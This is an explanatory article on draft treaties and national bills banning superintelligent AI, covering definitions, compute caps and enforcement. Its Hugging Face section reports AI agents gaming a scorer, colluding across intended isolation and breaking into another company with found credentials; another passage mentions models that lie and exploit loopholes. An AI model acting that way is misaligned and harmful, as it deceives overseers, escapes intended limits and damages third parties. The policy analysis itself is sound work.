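# Treaty bans on developing unbounded advanced AI and how they are drafted

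## What a treaty ban on advanced AI would be, and which texts exist

A treaty ban on advanced AI would be an agreement in which states promise not to build AI systems that could escape human control, and to stop anyone under their authority from building them. No such treaty is in force. The relevant texts are drafts, several of them by non-profit organisations, and older treaties, including those on nuclear and chemical weapons, from which the drafters have borrowed clauses.

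The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation. Its fifteen articles, which come with commentary, show the general structure of such a treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I forbids member states to build or deploy artificial superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction pursue it. That clause would be hard to apply by itself, since nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. So the draft also forbids or controls things that an inspector can count or look for: training runs above a set amount of computation, large clusters of AI chips outside monitored buildings, and certain lines of research. The remaining articles create a body to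 check compliance and set out what states may do about violations.

### Strong AI, AGI, ASI and unbounded systems

Strong AI is AI with general ability at or above human level. Philosophers also use the phrase for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, but the drafts deal only with what a system can do. Writers on the subject distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly as capable as a person across intellectual work, from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Each draft defines these terms in its own legal wording. In an earlier treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), ASI need only exceed human performance in "most or all domains", while Scher and colleagues describe it as substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

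Whether a ban starts at AGI or at ASI makes a large practical difference. Miotti's draft forbids both. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman is right, a treaty like Miotti's would outlaw a product that customers already use, while a ban on ASI alone would leave it on the market. The MIRI draft targets ASI but is meant to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI systems take over that research and produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years.

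An AI system is unbounded when nothing enforces a limit on its range of tasks, its actions or its growth in ability. The word does not appear in the definitions of Miotti's draft or of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaigning non-profit ControlAI wrote for the British Parliament, but both texts address the idea. Miotti's draft covers the range of tasks by defining AGI partly by the absence of any narrow or specific domain. ControlAI's bill covers actions by singling out capabilities that a system can exercise without meaningful human direction, such as breaking into computer networks or acquiring money. It would also limit growth in ability by making automated AI research and development an offence.

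The word "enforced" matters in that definition because an instruction alone is a weak limit. A developer can instruct a general-purpose model to answer only medical questions, but users can craft inputs that get round the instruction. Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that doing so was relatively easy with the leading models of the time. A system that only ever learned to read X-rays has a stronger limit, and the MIRI draft expressly allows narrow applications of that sort, including medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

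### How a treaty binds, and whom

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. It generally binds only its parties, the states that have agreed to be bound. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out most of the basic rules.

States usually join a treaty in two steps. First, a representative signs it, which signals support and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its duties, after obtaining any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that approval is a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is one reason American governments have signed several treaties they never ratified. A state that did not sign can accede instead, with the same effect as ratification. Miotti's draft follows this pattern and is open to every state.

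A reservation is a declaration by which a joining state excludes or alters one of its duties. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. A state that used a reservation to exempt its military programmes from an AI ban could still pursue ASI through them, which is the route its rivals have most reason to fear. Miotti's draft therefore covers both civilian and military development. One way to prevent such exemptions is to forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does for its articles.

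Drafters can also spread a ban over several documents. A protocol is a further treaty attached to an earlier one, and it binds only the states that accept it separately. For example, the 1985 ozone convention contained general duties, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added cuts in production. An annex is part of the treaty it belongs to and usually holds lists and technical detail. Treaties often make annexes quicker to amend than articles, which is useful for AI because numbers written into a treaty one year may be useless the next.

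A treaty ban would not bind companies directly. If Canada had joined a ban and a laboratory in Toronto began a forbidden training run, Canada would break the treaty by allowing the run to go ahead, but the laboratory would not, because it is not a party. This is why such texts are typically worded so that each state "undertakes to prohibit" certain conduct, as in Miotti's second article. The state has to pass a law, empower an authority to enforce it, and prosecute people who disobey. In Britain a ratified treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates, and in the United States criminal penalties require an act of Congress. A government that fails to get its law passed cannot use that failure as an excuse to the other parties.

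A treaty ban has two parts, a promise between states and the national law that carries it out, and either can exist without the other. The treaty drafts set out the promise, while the British and American bills would create national law without a treaty.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that developers cannot reliably control advanced AI. Engineers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and nobody can read a system's goals from those numbers or correct them by hand. Scher and colleagues point to existing models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Such systems are called misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their makers intended. While AI remains a tool, people can survive the damage and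 repair it. A misaligned ASI built in any country could permanently disempower humanity. It would plausibly cause human extinction, either deliberately, to prevent people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. The argument does not require certainty. In a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions, not measurements, but Scher and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry adopts strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

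On this view, the remedy has to be international because stopping alone achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but bound nobody else, the next closest competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Those who paused would lose their lead, and someone less cautious would build ASI anyway. Under a verified agreement, each side can stop on condition that the others stop too. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, and that this one would sacrifice useful capabilities, give up the American lead, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They still prefer it to licensing or a joint international project because they think regulators do not know how to align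 an ASI any better than companies do. Much of the case for a ban over strict regulation depends on this claim, so anyone who believes a competent licensing body could tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one has far less reason to accept it.

### The texts and their status in December 2026

Miotti drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which, like Miotti's, has remained a proposal. Miotti's own contribution was to centre the treaty on a compute cap, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps in a training run. The MIRI draft followed in November 2025, shortly after tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement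 named the conditions for lifting the prohibition but did not specify how to enforce it. Scher and colleagues present the draft's articles as an example of what the prohibition could look like in practice.

The national bills came in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and introduced the full text three weeks later.

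| Text | Date | Author | What it would ban | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap draft treaty | 2023 | Miotti | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and ASI | Model text, no parties |
| Statement on superintelligence | October 2025 | Tens of thousands of signatories | Developing superintelligence before there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | Public appeal, no legal force |
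| MIRI draft | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Developing or deploying ASI; training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some AI research | Model text, no parties |
| UK bill | September 2026 | ControlAI, introduced by Sobel | Developing, deploying or operating ASI; automated AI research and development | Private member's bill without government support |
| US bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Developing or deploying ASI; for a time, all advanced AI development | In committee in both chambers |

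Neither national bill is close to becoming law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator introduces without the government, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the British government had declined to support it but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, which expected the bill to go little further.

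The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ operations of training computation. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of a Congress, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next one, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported in December.

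Passed alone, either bill would be a unilateral halt of the kind that Scher and colleagues estimate would gain the United States about half a year. The sponsors of both therefore also aim for international agreement. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the page that introduces the text, calls domestic prohibition a first step towards an international agreement, and the bill lists progress towards one among its purposes. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to pursue agreements with other countries and to use export controls in the meantime. These clauses can require a government to seek a treaty, but they cannot make other countries join. National legislation can, however, settle in advance the offences, powers and penalties that each party would need when a treaty took effect.

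The nearest thing to a negotiation among governments is a British plan. The United Kingdom chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Sobel had pressed for its presidency to cover AI safety and regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has now promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released on 1 December 2026, lists four guardrails for the Compact, none of which is a ban on superintelligence: human ability to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse.

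The plan is closer to the preliminary steps MIRI imagines than to its draft treaty, which MIRI does not expect states to adopt straight away. In MIRI's sketch, the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that both can verify. Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The MIRI draft would require the United States to be a founding party.

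## Defining the banned system by what it can do

Bans on superintelligence define it by what it would be able to do, because nobody has built one that drafters could describe. Most weapons treaties describe an object. For example, the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines covers any mine designed to explode when a person touches it or comes near, and an engineer can check a mine against that description.

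### The wording of the drafts

Article II(2) of the MIRI draft defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system can meet this definition even if it is poor at some tasks. The draft defines AI broadly, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues admit that this definition needs refining to clearly exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new methods it doesn't cover.

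Section 3 of the UK bill sets a lower threshold. It covers an AI system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities. These are the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police.

Section 3 does not mention intelligence or require the system to act by itself. Under section 2, an "AI system" is anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Read literally, the two sections would cover an AI-guided weapon that could defeat British troops, even if soldiers aim and fire it. The ban also binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not assume that its own weapons were exempt. A court would probably read section 3 more narrowly in light of the bill's purpose. The drafters could have removed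 the doubt by adding the word "independently", which they define two sections later.

Sobel and ControlAI had tried a different wording earlier in 2026, in a "kill switch" amendment to another bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations letting a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and this could become the first legal definition of the term anywhere.

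That reading is generous, because the phrase appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament. The list gives "superintelligent AI" as one example of such systems. The shutdown power depends on a separate test, which requires the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of relevant computer networks, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The government has since rejected the kill-switch idea, according to Mondaq.

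The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that meets either of two tests. The first covers systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The second covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This human-level test covers far more systems than the MIRI definition and is easier to apply, since examiners can compare a model with people on ordinary tasks without risking a catastrophe.

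Whether a system "could" defeat humanity, or the police, depends on its opponents as well as on the system. A model might qualify as ASI in March but not in June because the government had repaired its networks. The definitions in the MIRI draft and the UK bill also do not settle whether a contained system counts. A developer might argue that a system locked in a building without an internet connection could not successfully execute anything, and so was not an ASI.

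### The outcome objection

A developer who wants to obey such a ban may not learn that a project is illegal until the forbidden system exists, because nobody can say exactly which abilities a model will have before it is trained. Even after training, nobody can safely test whether the model could destroy humanity.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a law banning whatever could lead to human extinction cannot take effect until the extinction has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. Regulation has to act before the harm, as it already does in other fields. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for poor security without showing that anyone intended a breach. A European manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was. The post calls for the same strict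 liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for the precursors of dangerous AI.

One possible reply is that law copes with vagueness all the time. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt (2024) had asked whether fuzzy definitions are among the real dealbreakers for an AGI ban. The lawyer answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Prison also makes people keep well clear of the line between legal and illegal conduct, while fines do not. The lawyer expects an AGI ban to rely on fines because the EU's AI Act does. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, obeying its letter while avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of what it was meant to achieve.

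The MIRI draft and the UK bill both define the banned system by what it could do, so they can cover a system that has harmed nobody. The claim that either law would always come too late is therefore overstated. Proof and fair warning are still problems. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, requires a criminal offence to be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. An accusation by one state will persuade others only if they can check it, and American and Chinese officials would be unlikely to agree on whether a rival's model could destroy humanity.

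The lawyer models a better definition on nuclear arms control, which uses exact figures: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The lawyer's post makes these figures sound more like treaty terms than they are. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the quantities of material to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from an informal export-control arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon. It has worked without a definition because weapon designers know what they are building and inspectors can measure the material. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a loosely worded headline ban, provided that exact measures are used to enforce it.

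For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds for abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources at scale, or systematic deception, though only as illustrations. The lawyer warns that if nobody defines such thresholds, policymakers will fall back on caps on computing power, which company lawyers will find ways around.

### Banning a purpose: the blinding laser protocol

A drafter could avoid predicting capabilities by defining the banned system by what its developers intend it to do. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, attached to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, takes this approach. Its first article forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The protocol does not prohibit incidental blinding during the legitimate use of another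 laser, such as a rangefinder, although armies must take feasible precautions against it. It also sets the threshold for blindness at eyesight below 20/200 on the standard chart.

A purpose test suits lasers because the maker chooses the power and wavelength of the beam and knows what they will do to an eye. AI developers have less control over what their systems can do. A company may train a model to be a better programming assistant and find that it has also become good at breaking into networks. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early against a new technology, but point out that it does not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. Their own Article I therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" ASI, whatever the developer intends. Accidental development matters more for ASI because it might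 leave nobody alive to correct the mistake, whereas an army can change its equipment after an accidental blinding.

### Catching the system before it exists

The MIRI draft handles the problem of proof with a deeming clause, a rule that treats one fact as proof of another. Article IV sets limits on AI development, including caps on training computation. Under Article II(2)(a), development that breaks these limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" (ASI). Because Article I forbids parties even to seek to develop ASI, the assumed aim is enough for a breach.

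Suppose a national weather agency trains a forecasting model above the cap without permission. The agency may have wanted only better forecasts, but the clause gives it no way to rebut the assumption. An inspector has to establish the size of the training run and the lack of authorisation, but doesn't have to predict what the model could do.

To gain this certainty, the clause assigns a sinister aim to people who may not have one. It also doesn't cover an ASI that someone might build below the cap with better algorithms. To cover such cases, Article II(3) defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating an ASI, including precursor steps. Later articles specify these, and the technical body can help extend the list.

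ControlAI's bill relies on warning signs in the AI system itself. A precursor skill is a capability whose growth people could reasonably regard as a sign that ASI is near. Section 5 requires the Home Secretary to specify four of them by regulation:

- **Cybersecurity attack:** gaining unauthorised access to networks or information systems.
- **Human manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into acts that foreseeably cause serious harm or threaten public safety, public health or national security.
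- **Financial resource acquisition:** obtaining or controlling enough money, credit or revenue to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **High-risk technology development:** designing, making or procuring dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or robots able to injure people.

A capability counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". Under section 5(4), this means that the system can exercise it without meaningful human control over the important steps. Human involvement falls short of such control if it is nominal or consists of supplying resources or access or carrying out the system's directions. For example, a model can still be acting independently when a fraudster asks it for money and then opens bank accounts on its instructions. The test also concerns what the system can do, however it is used, so a security consultant's approval of every step of an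 intrusion does not take a model outside section 5 if the model could have carried out the intrusion alone.

Under the bill, work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills counts as facilitating ASI, even if the skill has not reached a dangerous level. If an improvement has occurred, section 8(2) presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing ASI, though a prosecutor relying on recklessness would still have to show that the developer handled the risk unreasonably. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Developers can get some indication of this by testing a model before and after training, so the standard gives them more guidance than section 3 does.

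It is still not the bright line that the lawyer asked for, because "meaningful" has no number attached, although regulations may supply thresholds as evidence. It also sets no minimum level, so a model that went from very bad at hacking to slightly less bad might count. Hacking draws on general programming skill, so an ordinary upgrade to a coding model could trigger the presumption. An automated trading program that earned enough to rent its own servers would arguably have the financial skill. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, insists that the target is not AI in general, which Miotti calls vital for defence, science and the economy. That distinction is hard to maintain under Section 5, because these skills tend to improve as general-purpose models do.

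### The Hugging Face agents as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) lists the attack among the incidents that preceded the UK bill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the fullest independent account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research went to OpenAI and studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

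OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. About 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that received one began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used a shared store of software packages to post messages to one another. They were trying to fool the automated scorer and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of clues to how it worked.

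On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day the same agent devised a malicious dataset that let it read files on the company's servers, and another agent ran its own code on them. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face shut out those still running on 13 July. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

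Suppose that each text had been in force and had applied to OpenAI's work.

| Test | Would the agents have met it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article II(2) | Almost certainly not | Breaking into one company is far from being able to destroy humanity |
| MIRI draft, deeming clause | Probably | Leading models of 2026 very likely exceed the training cap |
| UK bill, section 3 | Probably not | The agents got past the security of companies, not of the state |
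| UK bill, cybersecurity attack skill | Yes | They broke in without human direction |
| Kill switch amendment, emergency test | No | The attack posed no evident catastrophic risk, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model |
| US bill, human-level test | Arguable | The models had expert hacking skills but unreliable judgement |

The clearest disagreement is within the UK bill. OpenAI's staff supplied the computers and told each agent to use only the specified flaw, but no human chose Hugging Face as a target, found the credentials or wrote the malicious dataset. The agents therefore plainly had the cybersecurity skill "independently". Having the skill is not itself an offence. OpenAI's position would depend on whether its training had materially improved that skill, and OpenAI redacted part of METR's account of how the research model was trained.

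Section 3 is harder to apply. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face is one of the four protected authorities, but the definition depends on what a system *can* do. Agents that took production credentials from a technology company might have done the same to a police database, and METR's remit did not cover whether they would have caused worse harm in other circumstances. Even if they could have, a prosecutor would still have to show that they could seriously damage national security.

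The answer might also depend on whether a court judged the agents individually or as a group. METR found that they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents wrecked their own runs to gather information for the rest. Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems", which suggests that ControlAI means to cover groups, but section 3 refers to "an AI system". British statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural, but that rule does not settle whether a court may add up the abilities of 1,200 agents. The bill mentions the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities" only among the subjects of an annual report on international risks. A sentence in section 3 on systems acting together would make clear whether their abilities count collectively.

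The kill switch amendment has a different gap, because its emergency test covers only AI that is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. That would include GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack. A developer's most capable system is often unreleased, so a definition limited to released systems leaves out the most likely source of a first ASI.

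A ban modelled on the laser protocol would not have covered the agents either, because OpenAI did not design them to attack other companies. Article II(2) would not have covered them on its own, even though *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of METR's investigators, calls the episode a major warning shot and possibly the last. The agents were very good at hacking but had poor judgement. Early on they had worked out how to generate the answers for full marks, but they held back to avoid failing a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on.

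Under the deeming clause, none of this behaviour would matter. According to Scher and colleagues, several near-frontier models of 2025 were slightly above the MIRI draft's cap. OpenAI's 2026 models were very probably further above it. If OpenAI had trained them without authorisation while the treaty was in force, it would have breached the treaty during training, before any agent was given an ExploitGym task.

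## Defining the ban by measurable limits on computation

The deeming clause depends on a cap that an inspector can check, and the drafters capped the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A developer can estimate that number before the run starts from the number of chips, their speed and the days booked. In explaining how it chose its thresholds, MIRI says it would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can measure those in advance.

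Predicting a model's abilities from the amount of computation used to train it is mostly guesswork. AI companies use scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller training runs, to estimate how well a bigger model will predict the next word in text it has not seen. Nobody knows what score on that test would mean that a model could automate AI research, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI accepts that its cap is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train an ASI with the methods available when the agreement begins.

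A project is also easiest to notice during training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, as Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026).

### The MIRI draft's limits

The MIRI draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at that limit would have cost about a million dollars in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and may use only techniques on an official list. Developers need not report runs below 10²² FLOP.

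A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training on large datasets. This limit mainly targets models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

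The definitions in Article II do not specify whether the compute used in successive runs on the same model is added together. A hundred post-training runs of just under 10²² FLOP would total nearly 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the post-training limit, yet none would need approval. An inspector could argue that they formed a single run, but a sentence capping the cumulative total would remove the ambiguity.

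The draft is more precise about how to count operations. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and AI chips typically work about twice as fast each time the number of bits halves. The draft counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format used, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations therefore counts in full, although it equals only about half as many 16-bit operations. A run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴, which exceeds the limit.

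Miotti's 2023 draft sets the same numerical cap as the MIRI draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, but defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. If operations are converted by bit length, this cap would allow up to 4 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations, four times as many as the MIRI draft allows. Read literally, Miotti's draft would not count 8-bit operations at all.

The MIRI draft also limits how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored buildings. The limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed it. A set of chips also exceeds the limit if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even if the chips are slow. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to hinder distributed training, in which separate sites train one model together. Chips at different sites count as one cluster if the connection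 between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second or if they work on the same job.

### From chips to days

The chip limit and the training limits are consistent. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and about twice as many 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the chip's maximum speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so 16 H100s perform about 16 × 989 trillion, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶, useful operations per second.

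At that rate, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring would take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP would require an illegal run a hundred times as long, about two years. MIRI considers a run of that length unprecedented and thinks somebody might detect it.

Distributed training weakens this protection. If 100 sites with 16 H100s each worked together without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days. The draft treats them as a single covered cluster, so the arrangement would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

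### How quickly the limits erode

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then do in a week what takes them two years now. To keep the same protection, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to a single chip after two and a half years.

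The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is slightly lower. It pools four earlier estimates into a yearly improvement of about 2.5 times, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5 times a year, the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take five years.

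Tadepalli's figure is a poor replacement for Ho's, however, because it rests mainly on the computation needed to run a finished model, and the cap applies to training. Recent estimates for training are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold a year for modern models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Ho now suggests about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold by comparing individual models, a method it describes as unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on the method of averaging, and predicted about 20-fold for the following year.

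| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation needed | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly for running models | 2.5-fold | 5.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI's forecast | 20-fold | 1.5 years |
| MIRI's highest estimate | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The highest figures probably overstate how soon someone could build a first ASI below the cap. MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how little computation later developers needed to match an earlier model's ability. Those developers can reduce the computation they need by training on a stronger model's output. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. The developers of the first ASI would have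 no existing ASI's output to train on.

A cap might also slow the erosion by stopping developers from scaling up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Developers who couldn't train larger models would gain less from such changes. The evidence is thin, because the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³. Ho also notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

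Ho's tenfold estimate is a more prudent basis for a treaty than the older threefold one, because setting the cap too high would be so damaging. On that estimate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one chip within about 14 months. Miotti's draft schedules its first review of the cap a year after the treaty takes effect, and by then a 10²⁴ run could produce what had required 10²⁵ at the start. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after publication. After two years at the tenfold rate, a 10²⁴ run would be as productive as a 10²⁶ run in late 2025, which was close to the frontier. The cap therefore needs either frequent reductions or restrictions on the research that weakens it, and the MIRI draft provides for both.

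### Why the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand

Every recent frontier model with a reliable estimate was trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the MIRI cap. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4's release in 2025, the largest runs of 2026 exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP. But RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep the figures secret.

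In December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so that data centre could reach the MIRI cap in less than four hours.

Other proposals would leave more of these models legal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

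| Proposal (all 2025) | Training forbidden above | Training regulated above | Limits on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, forbidden above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, forbidden above 10²⁰ |

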